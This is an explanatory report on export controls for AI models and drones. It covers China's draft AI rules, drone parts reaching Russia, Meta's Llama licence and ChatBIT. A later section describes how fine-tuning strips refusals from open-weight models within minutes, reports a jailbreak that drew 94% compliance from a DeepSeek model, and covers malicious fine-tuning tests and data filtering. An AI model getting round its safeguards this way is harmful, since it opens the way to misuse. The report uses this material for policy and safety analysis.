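On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day, and the public could comment until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, explains that a large model would need an export licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (the same number as in the abandoned American rule), had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. A model trained on certain important Chinese data could also fall under the controls.

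Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max each have more than two trillion parameters, but their open versions would be exempt because anyone can download them. The same applies to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten. ERNIE 5.0 also has more than two trillion, but it would not be exempt because it is closed.

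A commerce ministry spokesperson, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, treated a new open-source release as a technology export that would get an automatic licence almost as soon as the developer reported it. In the United States, publishing software generally takes it outside the EAR without any report. China would learn of a release as it happened and could later make the licensing procedure stricter. The draft catalogue also bans some exports completely, including technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and automatic licences presumably would not be available for those.

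Chinese companies could still sell access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. 第一财经's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026) reports the ministry's explanation that such sales do not count as exporting the model's technology. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count. The American order of June had required a licence even for online access.

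| Measure | Closed models | Published weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Licence to export the most capable models' weights | Exempt | Abandoned in May 2025, formally repealed in November 2026 |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Licence for two models, including access by foreigners | Not covered | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Licence to install restricted models abroad, but not to sell online access | Exempt if already public, automatic licence for new releases | Consultation closed, final list pending |

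The exemption may not last in its present form. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

### Does the exemption encourage publication?

One argument for narrowing the exclusion is that the law can make careful sharing harder than careless sharing. A company that finds controlled information about a pathogen in its model's answers might need a licence to share them privately with foreign experts, but not to post everything online, if it did so lawfully. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue more generally that rules meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk.

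It is less clear that companies respond to this incentive. Publishing the weights gives competitors much of the benefit of the developer's spending on training. When Anthropic faced a licence requirement, it turned its models off and did not publish them. Under China's draft, the developer of ERNIE 5.0 could keep selling online access, so it would gain little from publishing the model just to avoid a licence. The incentive is probably strongest for a company that already wanted to publish, or a small one without export lawyers, and it may remove a reason for such companies to hesitate. No developer is known to have released weights mainly to escape export law.

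A control on publication would have its own problems. As Vagle (2026) acknowledges in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Bernstein's program expressed ideas that another programmer could read, which is hardly true of a file of weights, so a court might treat the file more like a machine part. But requiring developers to get a licence before publishing is the kind of restriction that American judges distrust most. Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. For other licensed speech, such protections have included short deadlines for officials and quick court review.

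Enforcement would also be difficult. If Anthropic could not check the nationality of users who had accounts, a website that offers anonymous downloads could not do so either. A licence to publish weights only to people in friendly countries would therefore be useless, and the government would have to either allow the release or forbid it. Khawam thinks that export controls can still reduce the risks from open-weight models, but only if they apply at the right points, because the developer loses control of the weights once they are published.

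Thousands of people have contributed to PX4, and a new autopilot needs only a few good programmers and some drones for testing. By contrast, few companies can train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so officials would know whom to watch. The government could ask each of these companies for notice before a release, much as it once asked for emails about published encryption code. A notice requirement would be easier to defend in court than a ban and would give officials time to test the model, but it would achieve nothing if they had no power to act on the results.

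American law would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model a few months later. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open-source models are likely to leak, and that decisions about how to release each model should depend on its risks. Another article, from August 2026, argues that ending American open-weight development would push users worldwide to Chinese models without slowing China down. The Just Security article makes this point about governments, universities and start-ups that cannot afford to build their own models. Both objections are strong if the published model adds little to what is already available. They are weaker if an American company is about to publish a model well beyond every open one, since a delay of even a few months could give hospitals and software companies time to prepare.

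Excessive control can also damage security, which is the dilemma behind CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Researchers who find faults in open models often work in other countries, and a vague rule could stop them from asking for the weights or stop developers from sharing them. The case for keeping the exclusion is much easier to make for ordinary flight code, because both sides in Ukraine already have their own versions and a new licence requirement would mainly burden the volunteers who still fix the originals.

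## Export controls on drone parts and finished drones

Export law mostly does not restrict published flight code, so governments have concentrated on drone parts such as motors, antennas and chips. They can require a licence to export a finished drone, restrict exports of its parts, or ban sales to particular buyers and countries.

### Limits on range, payload and endurance

The oldest limits on finished drones come from the Missile Technology Control Regime. Its strictest category covers drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members should export these only on "rare occasions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports that the Trump administration loosened its reading of the guidelines in 2025, partly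 to compete with Turkey and China.

Few drones in the war in Ukraine come near the payload limit. The Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed 136, carries a warhead of up to 90 kg, according to Vindobona's *High-tech from Styria in Russian Drones* (2026).

For commercial drones, endurance usually matters more. Until 2026 the United States restricted exports of drones that could fly beyond their operator's sight for an hour, or for 30 minutes if they could also handle strong gusts. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) dropped the licence requirement for exporting drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members, because of the drones' "broad foreign availability". In August it raised the main limit to three hours and abolished the wind test, as the law firm WSGR explains. Two months later China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) announced its own three-hour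 limit in *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号 公布优化调整无人机相关物项出口管制措施的决定*.

| Civil drone that can fly out of sight | United States, since August 2026 | China, since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flies for less than 30 minutes | No licence for most countries | No licence |
| Flies for 30 minutes to 3 hours | No licence for most countries | Registration before each shipment, if it copes with gusts of 46.3 km/h |
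| Flies for 3 hours or more | Licence for all countries except Australia, Canada and the UK | Licence |
| Has a range of 300 km or more | Missile controls as well | Licence |

A range limit catches some aircraft that an endurance limit would miss. The Geran-5, a fast Russian drone that first appeared in early 2026, flies for only about two hours but covers up to 950 km, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in RBC-Ukraine. (Governments would treat it as a weapon anyway, but a civil aircraft could have the same performance.)

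FPV drones, whose batteries last minutes, fall far below all these limits. Yet Ukraine's security council attributes most Russian losses to them, and in Operation Spider's Web, trucks made up for the drones' short range by carrying them close to their targets. Governments could lower the limits, but they would then have to require export licenses for ordinary camera drones, which buyers can get from many other countries.

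The American rule makes exceptions for small drones with sensitive equipment. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that a short-endurance drone with certain thermal cameras or navigation sensors still needs a licence for most countries, so that nobody can buy a cheap drone and remove the camera. A drone with even one feature added for a military customer may also fall into a stricter class. The Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its controls on some parts for military drones, such as propellers and chargers, because these parts provide no significant military capability.

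### Sanctions that depend on the buyer

A satellite navigation module that works in an e-scooter also works in a drone, so no technical limit can separate the two uses. Sanctions avoid this problem by restricting who may buy the part. Under US rules, even the least sensitive drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight need a licence for export to Russia, Belarus and Iran. The United States, Britain, Canada, Taiwan and Japan have also sanctioned the Special Technology Centre (STC), the St Petersburg company that makes Russia's Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone. American suppliers can no longer sell ordinary microchips to STC, although most other customers can buy them freely.

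Sanctions lists restrict only the companies named on them. In *‘Dual-use’ case*, Höller (2024) identified a Russian manufacturer that produced more than 1,000 drones in 2023 and advertised attack models, but was on no Western sanctions list as of September 2024.

Governments also have to watch many suppliers. The table below lists parts of the V2U, a Russian strike drone that uses AI to select targets and navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. cUAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI-guided Russian drone built with foreign components* summarises the details, which Ukrainian military intelligence published.

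| Part of the V2U | Company or country |
|---|---|
| Engine, GPS module, servos, storage drive, rangefinder, speed controllers, power supplies | China |
| Minicomputer | Leetop, China |
| AI processor | NVIDIA, United States |
| Image sensor | Sony, Japan |
| Relay | TE Connectivity, Ireland |
| Modem and router | Russian label, reportedly Chinese parts |
| SIM card | A Ukrainian mobile operator |

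One drone therefore relies on companies in at least four foreign countries and on its target's phone network. The processor is probably the hardest part to replace, which is why so much attention goes to controlling AI chips. Most of the other parts have close substitutes, and Russia can get nearly all of them from China.

### The buyers behind the Orlan-10

The Orlan-10 drone finds targets for Russian artillery. When one is overhead, the guns can fire within three minutes after a target is detected, compared with about 20 minutes otherwise. *The Orlan Complex* (Byrne, Watling and colleagues, 2022) traces the drone's foreign parts using bank, customs and company records.

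STC did not appear to import any parts itself. It paid tens of millions of dollars to SMT-iLogic, a St Petersburg company that two STC shareholders had helped found. Their names disappeared from SMT-iLogic's records in 2017. SMT-iLogic was not under sanctions, so it could order parts without alerting sellers the way STC's name would have.

Between October 2020 and February 2022, one supplier, based in Florida, sent more than 1,300 small computer modules to SMT-iLogic and another St Petersburg importer. Investigators had found the same model of module inside an Orlan-10. US prosecutors charged the supplier's owner in 2022 with illegally exporting restricted goods, but by then other companies were supplying the same importers. The largest of these companies, in Hong Kong, shipped the importers over $9 million of components after the invasion. In the three years before the invasion, it had shipped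 a little over $10 million to all its Russian customers combined.

Byrne and colleagues still thought cutting off the parts would help Ukraine. Each change to the Orlan-10's design requires about three months of testing and certification, plus the time to find a substitute. But Russia faces that delay only if it runs out of the original part, and imports of the necessary parts rose in 2022.

### From an antenna maker to a Geran

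Investigators have traced another part, a satellite antenna, from the sales office to the wreckage. Most Gerans fly to stored coordinates using satellite signals to find their position, so Ukraine jams or imitates those signals. The drones resist this with antennas made of several small elements. Electronics compare the signals at each element to find the direction of the jamming, then suppress reception from there. An antenna with 16 elements can suppress jamming from 15 sources. Without such an antenna, a jammed drone has to rely on motion sensors, whose errors build up over hours of flight.

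Nordsint, an investigative group working with The Insider, found antennas labeled for "grain combine harvesters" in debris from Geran drones. Their product codes began with HX, like those of the Chinese antenna maker Harxon. A journalist posing as a supplier to Russian military drone factories then contacted Harxon's sales address. A representative was willing to sell but wanted another company's name on the contract "because it's sensitive".

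That company was NavX, which was registered in July 2025 and had almost no online presence. Its salesman moved the conversation to Telegram and offered antennas with seven, eight and 16 channels, at about $7,200, $8,100 and $15,900 each. Nordsint ordered 200. The invoice was for ¥13.1 million (about $1.93 million), with delivery to Russia and payment into an account at the Russian bank VTB. The salesman said NavX was working with Alabuga, the site in Tatarstan where Russia builds Geran drones.

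Antennas captured in Ukraine are stronger evidence than an invoice, which proves only that somebody was willing to sell. The antennas carried two of the model numbers that NavX offered, and one sticker was identical to a sticker in the salesman's photographs. The stickers described the antennas in Chinese as equipment for agricultural machinery. Nordsint infers that the stickers were meant to deceive Chinese customs officers, since Russian officers probably wouldn't understand them.

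Trade records show that a company based at Alabuga imported more than $1 million of Harxon antennas in August and September 2024, some through Chinese and Turkish intermediaries and some directly from Harxon. The declared dimensions of the direct shipments matched a single small antenna element, but their weight and value fitted complete anti-jamming antennas better. NavX does not appear in the Russian trade data, so nobody has documented its deliveries.

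Harxon denies the account. It says the salesman was not its employee and acted alone, although his LinkedIn profile listed Harxon as his employer from 2019 and he appeared in pictures on its website. Harxon also has legitimate civilian customers in Russia.

Western controls on components could hardly have stopped these antennas. According to the salesman, the only foreign component was a cheap Samsung capacitor. China's ban on selling such goods to military users applied, and is probably why the seller used the farm labels and the second company. Those precautions must have taken the seller some effort, though setting up a company is much easier than setting up an antenna factory.

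Other sellers used different routes. In a separate investigation, Nordsint spoke to a maker of radio modems of a type found in Gerans. The maker kept some products in a Moscow warehouse, and its representative recommended sending others through Kyrgyzstan or Turkey. Another trader offered fibre-optic cable on behalf of a textile company that had declared more than $10 million of exports to Russia as bicycles and bicycle parts. Nobody inspected those shipments, so the declarations may have been accurate.

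### Component makers that refuse weapons work

The Swiss company u-blox has prohibited the use of its satellite navigation modules in weapons since 2002. In 2022 it extended the ban to all military drones and stopped selling to Russia, Belarus and occupied parts of Ukraine. It later stopped sales to the whole Eurasian Economic Union, Russia's free-trade zone, which blocks some of the obvious routes for resale to Russia. Its contracts require distributors to follow the weapons policy. As written, the ban on military drones also applies to Ukraine's.

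u-blox modules still turn up in Russian drones, including one made in March 2025, three years after the company ended its Russian sales. According to Swissinfo, u-blox says its mass-produced modules are also used in e-scooters and construction equipment, and that people can easily remove and reuse them. Some of the modules may have come from scooters, but the Orlan-10's importers bought u-blox products in bulk from a Hong Kong company in 2022.

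Like DJI's halt in sales, u-blox's policy controls the first sale but has little effect on resales. It does make diversion easier to investigate, because u-blox can ask a distributor where a batch went. Each module has a production date and a first buyer, whereas a downloaded copy of ArduPilot has neither.

European components in general have followed similar routes. CyNews' *Made in the EU, Dropped on Kyiv* describes trade records of 672 shipments of sanctioned European components to Russia between January 2024 and March 2025. The shipments came from 178 companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong, and the investigation found no sign that the European manufacturers had broken any law. Each company made fewer than four shipments on average, so sanctioning one reseller stops very little trade.

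### China's controls since 2023

China makes most of the world's small drones and their parts, so its export rules matter more than any other country's. Guo Xiaobing, an arms-control researcher at a Chinese think tank, describes their history in 第一财经. In July 2023 China began to control exports of powerful drone engines, long-range radio equipment, some radars and counter-drone systems. It also imposed temporary controls on drones over 7 kg with high military potential.

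In July 2024, China ended its temporary drone export controls and relaxed the rules for consumer drones, but added precise motion sensors to its export control list. It also banned exporting any unlisted drone if the seller knew, or should have known, that it was for military use.

The rules of 18 November 2026 are looser in some ways and stricter in others. The endurance limit rose from one hour to three, although drones that fly for 30 minutes or more may still need registration. A spraying drone now needs a licence only if its tank holds more than 80 litres, up from 20. China also dropped the special ban on selling unlisted drones for military purposes. Guo writes that the general export law still applies, but mentions only threats to national security, weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. Quadcopters for military use may therefore have become easier to export legally.

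The stricter rules cover components. They added motors, speed controllers and carbon-fibre propeller blades to the list, but only large ones. A motor needs a licence only if it runs on at least 48 volts, delivers at least 3 kilowatts in total and at least 3 kilowatts per kilogram, and turns no faster than 3,000 times a minute. Motors like this are used on heavy lifting drones. An FPV drone's motor typically uses about half that voltage and turns several times as fast, so it needs no licence.

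The rule sets no such limit for autopilots, so exporters need a licence for any autopilot "specially designed" for unmanned aircraft. Read literally, this could include the cheap flight controllers that run ArduPilot or Betaflight. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so it is too early to know how customs officers will apply it.

Ukraine welcomed the new rules. According to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026), the rules cover some of the engines in Russia's Shahed-type drones, although powerful engines had been on China's list since 2023. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, said that some critical components were still not covered. Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026) reports that the ministry has promised to approve applications that meet its requirements, so listed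 parts can still leave China.

### Prices, delays and home production

The best price figures are for the fibre-optic cable used in drones that jammers cannot stop. A Chinese trader told Nordsint that a kilometre had cost $13 before the spring festival and about $30 afterwards. One factory was fully booked until the end of August, and another seller raised its quote by $1.46 a kilometre within a day. Nordsint's order for 50-kilometre spools came to about $1,390 each, at least three times the price of a basic FPV drone. Ukrainian buyers also paid more. In March, the head of Vyriy Drone said a 35-kilometre coil cost $700, or $20 a kilometre.

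Ukrainian drone attacks on a Russian fibre plant in Saransk probably affected the price of fibre more than export controls did. The attacks stopped production at the plant, after which Russia imported all its fibre from China. Russia's imports reached 10.5% of world production in 2025, having never exceeded 1% before.

Financial sanctions caused smaller, clearer difficulties. One seller said that banks often returned dollar payments for goods with a Russian delivery address. Another wanted advance notice of any transfer, in case its bank had flagged the account. Most sellers had another way to take payment, usually an account at VTB. One trader who had not sold to Russia for eight years offered to open a VTB account and register a new company.

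The Russian and Ukrainian armies both still depend on Chinese suppliers. According to Bloomberg figures cited by The Moscow Times, China provides nearly 90% of Russia's supply of restricted technology, up from 80% a year earlier, so sanctions seem to have redirected the trade more than they reduced it. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026) reports that Ukraine obtained a European Union exemption in 2026 to buy Chinese drone components. Both countries have still increased their production of FPV drones to millions a year. The controls may have delayed drones or made them more expensive, but nobody has measured by how much.

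### Where one supplier has leverage

Relying on a single country for drones and parts gives that country considerable power. On 5 August 2026 China began to review every export of listed drones and key parts to the United States case by case, and removed the usual shortcuts, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). China could treat shipments to Russia the same way. In August 2025 it exported 527,865 kilometres of optical fibre to Russia and 116 kilometres to Ukraine, according to a Washington Post count that Nordsint cites, though Ukraine may have bought more through other countries.

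The antennas are a narrower opportunity. Nordsint found that Harxon and NavX products made up most of the satellite navigation systems in Geran debris. Russia could replace a reseller quickly, but it would have trouble replacing the source of most of its antennas. Chinese inspectors could visit the factory. Western governments also have some influence, because Harxon has distributors in 27 countries and would lose business if it were sanctioned. No Western government had sanctioned Harxon when Nordsint published its findings in 2026, although Harxon's parent company was under American sanctions for an unrelated reason.

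Vlasiuk says Ukraine has given China detailed information about the components and their manufacturers. Production dates on captured engines should eventually show whether China acted on this information, because an engine made after 18 November 2026 should not have left China without a licence.

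## Meta's Llama and later open-weight models: use rules and removable safeguards

Meta owns the rights to Llama, the family of language models it began to release in 2023, so it could write a rule on military use into the licence, whereas ArduPilot's developers could put their weapons rule only in a code of conduct. Llama's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Researchers linked to China's armed forces built a military chatbot on Llama anyway, and within days of the news Meta allowed American defence agencies to use the model.

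### ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on Llama

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) brought the chatbot, ChatBIT, to wide attention on 1 November 2024. Its six developers came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to process intelligence and answer questions relevant to operational decisions.

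Such work no longer needs a large budget. According to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Chinese researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model stores its weights in large tables called matrices. In a Llama of this size, a typical matrix has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, for instance one of 5,120 by 8 and another of 8 by 5,120, which hold 81,920 numbers between them. The researchers then have to train only about 0.3% as many numbers as the full matrix contains. (The width of 8 is a common choice, not a detail of ChatBIT.)

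It is unclear which Llama the Chinese team used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but give a release date of February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. The difference has a small legal consequence. Meta offered the first model's weights only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them over BitTorrent about a week later. If the team used a leaked copy, they may never have been asked to accept Meta's terms.

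There is little evidence that ChatBIT worked well. Its developers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another descendant of Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, two standard scores that measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue will pick up military phrasing, so a higher score doesn't show better judgement. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) in ordinary training. That comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning always uses far less data. But Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT can do, and the developers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

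Other Chinese papers describe experiments with Llama. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft manufacturer, had Llama 2 choose the general settings for jamming an enemy's radar in a simulation, while a second program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination raised the simulated score by 25 to 31%. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops, and another paper discusses using Llama to sort police reports. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that the adaptations are improving China's defences, but papers about prototypes and simulations can't prove that.

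Llama probably saved these teams some time, but they could soon have switched to a Qwen model of similar size, which Alibaba published in September 2023. In February 2025 NORINCO presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek, as Reuters reported that October. By then a perfectly enforced ban on Llama would have changed little except which model the PLA used.

### Meta's exception for American defence

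On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta approved Llama for US defence agencies and their contractors, despite its own acceptable use policy (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors*, 2024). Clegg's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) listed partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the arms maker Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for more plainly military work, such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities. In September 2025 Meta extended the offer to NATO and several more allies in Europe and Asia.

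Meta was now using its ban on military use to choose which military users could have Llama, rather than to keep it out of war. Until that November, the ban had probably restrained American contractors more than it restrained the PLA, because the contractors' lawyers checked licence terms.

Both countries wanted open weights for much the same reasons. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* argues that the Pentagon could run an open model on its own computers and add classified information without involving the model's developer. It could also hire a different company to maintain the model later. The US Army values that kind of independence highly. It rejected a bid for a new aircraft that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder's plan for sharing technical data was incomplete. CSIS was describing likely benefits, though, and recommended that the Pentagon start collecting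 data on where it used open models.

### What a use restriction can do

Unlike an open-source licence, Llama's licence restricts how the model may be used. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* incorporates a separate acceptable use policy that users must follow. The policy covers much more than weapons. For example, Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that an electric company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, because the grid is critical infrastructure. Anyone considering a prohibited use can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case. Meta can do this because, unlike ArduPilot's developers, it is the sole owner.

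Meta would have had difficulty enforcing its licence against the Academy of Military Science. Under the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which follows California law, Meta may end the licence of a user who breaks any term, and the user must then delete the model. ChatBIT's base model had earlier terms. Meta could send a letter and, if that failed, sue. An American court would first have to decide whether it could hear a case against part of a foreign state, and whether the researchers had ever accepted the contract. If Meta won, it would still need someone in China to make the academy delete its files. A copyright claim would face the same obstacle, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights.

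Meta would also have to discover the violation, since a downloaded model sends no data back to the company. It could learn about ChatBIT because the developers named Llama in a published paper, which a more secretive institute would not have done. The Jamestown Foundation calls the restrictions "paper tigers". Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it apparently took nobody to court.

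That criticism is fair for a foreign army but too harsh for a company with customers or property in the United States, which has something to lose in a Californian court. It is hard to find out how often developers pursue such companies. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

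Meta has since dropped the restriction for one of its models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family, as a closed model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes as a clean break from Llama. It returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, so the PLA may use Glimmer on the same terms as anyone else. Meta seems to have been responding to competition. Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) describes an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

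| | ArduPilot (GPLv3) | Llama (Meta's own licence) | Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May an army use it? | Yes | Only with Meta's permission | Yes |
| Can the owner end permission because of how somebody uses it? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the owner see how people use a downloaded copy? | No | No | No |
| What must a company include if it distributes a changed version? | Source code, or an offer of it | Meta's licence and a "Built with Llama" notice | The licence text and a notice of the changes |

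### Why fine-tuning removes refusals

Safeguards trained into a model work without legal enforcement, but they are easy to undo. The model first learns from an enormous amount of text, some of which may concern toxins or ways to break into computers. The developer then trains it on requests it should decline, which shifts the weights until refusal becomes the most likely response but leaves most of the earlier knowledge in place.

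A model's refusals are a tendency spread across the same weights as everything else it does, so they can't be protected separately, and more training on different examples can reverse them. The Russian programmers who disabled the motor-stop command in ExpressLRS had to find the relevant lines of code, but someone who fine-tunes a model needs only examples of the behaviour they want and doesn't have to know how it refuses. Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research reported in *Badllama 3* (2024) that, on a single graphics processor, removing the refusals took one minute for a small Llama 3 model and half an hour for one with 70 billion parameters.

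Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users did this while fine-tuning a model for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without knowing it.

Users can bypass the safeguards on some open models without modifying the weights. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to avoid refusals, on a version of DeepSeek's R1. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison.

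### Tests of what remains after tampering

Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer has to test a model without them to measure the risk of releasing it. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text.

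The maliciously trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially add to what they could do. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

This is a demanding test, because few attackers have OpenAI's staff, computers and training methods. OpenAI, however, ran it on its own product, which it wanted to release. The result describes what people could do with the model in the summer of 2025, but the weights will stay available as fine-tuning methods improve. Comparing the model with other open models also allows small increases in risk that add up over many releases.

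O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place. For *Deep Ignorance*, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents about biological threats removed. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small classifier model to check the doubtful ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

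They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, or roughly two thousand books. Refusals and similar safeguards had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in a prompt or let the model search for it. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because a model can program well without training on facts about pathogens, but much of the knowledge needed for hacking is also needed for programming. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, is almost 120 times as large as the 6.9-billion-parameter filtered model, and a larger model may be able to work out more of what the filter removed.

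A later test of filtering was less encouraging. Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA rather than text, and its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on the sequences of 110 viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and it could pick out some mutations that help the Covid virus escape immunity, though it scored only 0.6 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1. The missing ability came back only partly and weakly, but the result shows that filtering is less effective when the removed data is compact and easy to collect again.

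Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports extra safety training and "strong safeguards", and says the model met the thresholds for release in the company's own framework. Good refusals protect people who use the model unmodified. The announcement gives no figure for what the model can do after fine-tuning, which is the useful result for anyone prepared to fine-tune it.

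### Open-weight models in late 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models are still Chinese, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Meta says its 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open is the most capable American one, and Amazon added Ergo to the American models on 1 December. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

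Open-weight models seem to lag behind closed models by less than they used to. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The British government's July 2026 estimate was 4 to 7 months, but it used a different method and covered only cyberattacks, so the two estimates give only a rough idea of the trend. CSIS's 2024 paper cited exercises on biological weapons in which teams with a language model did about as well as teams without one. The models in those exercises were far weaker than those anyone can download today, so the finding is no longer very reassuring.

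Strong models have also become easier to run privately. According to Meta, Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, because it uses only 42 billion of its parameters at a time.

Companies differ in how carefully they test models before publishing them. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would have judged too dangerous. Mistral had described how it moderated users' requests but had not described any tests of dangerous capabilities, and Meta had released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Meta did better with Muse Spark Open, publishing detailed safety results alongside the model and promising a full evaluation report.

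### Recorded harm

The best documented harm involves image models, not language models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove sexual images of children from the internet, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them illegal under British law. Offenders were using openly available image software, which they could adapt and run offline where no company would notice. The evidence is strong because trained analysts looked at the images themselves. Openness mattered a great deal, since companies that host closed image models can block such requests and report the user.

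Evidence about cyberattacks is weaker. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware called LAMEHUG that sent instructions to one of Alibaba's Qwen models and ran the commands it returned to gather files from the victim's computer. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. A programmer could have written such simple commands in advance, so the model may have added little. The attackers also used a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face instead of running their own, so the company could have cut off their access.

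A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware powered by AI. The program, PromptLock, used the smaller version of gpt-oss to write its code as it ran. It was actually a prototype by researchers at New York University, and no criminal had used it. Anyone counting AI-powered attacks has to allow for mistakes like this.

Companies and armies have every reason to hide successful misuse, so the short list of confirmed cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

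### Recorded benefits

Much of the evidence for defensive use comes from companies with something to sell. Lockheed Martin (2024) says it built Llama into a tool that runs on its own premises and searches large collections of documents. The claim is believable, but Lockheed didn't report how much time or money the tool saved. A closed model run by another company would have been harder to use there.

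Scientific results are easier to check. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. The researchers had built the models themselves, so they did not need published weights, but other laboratories need them to repeat or extend the work.

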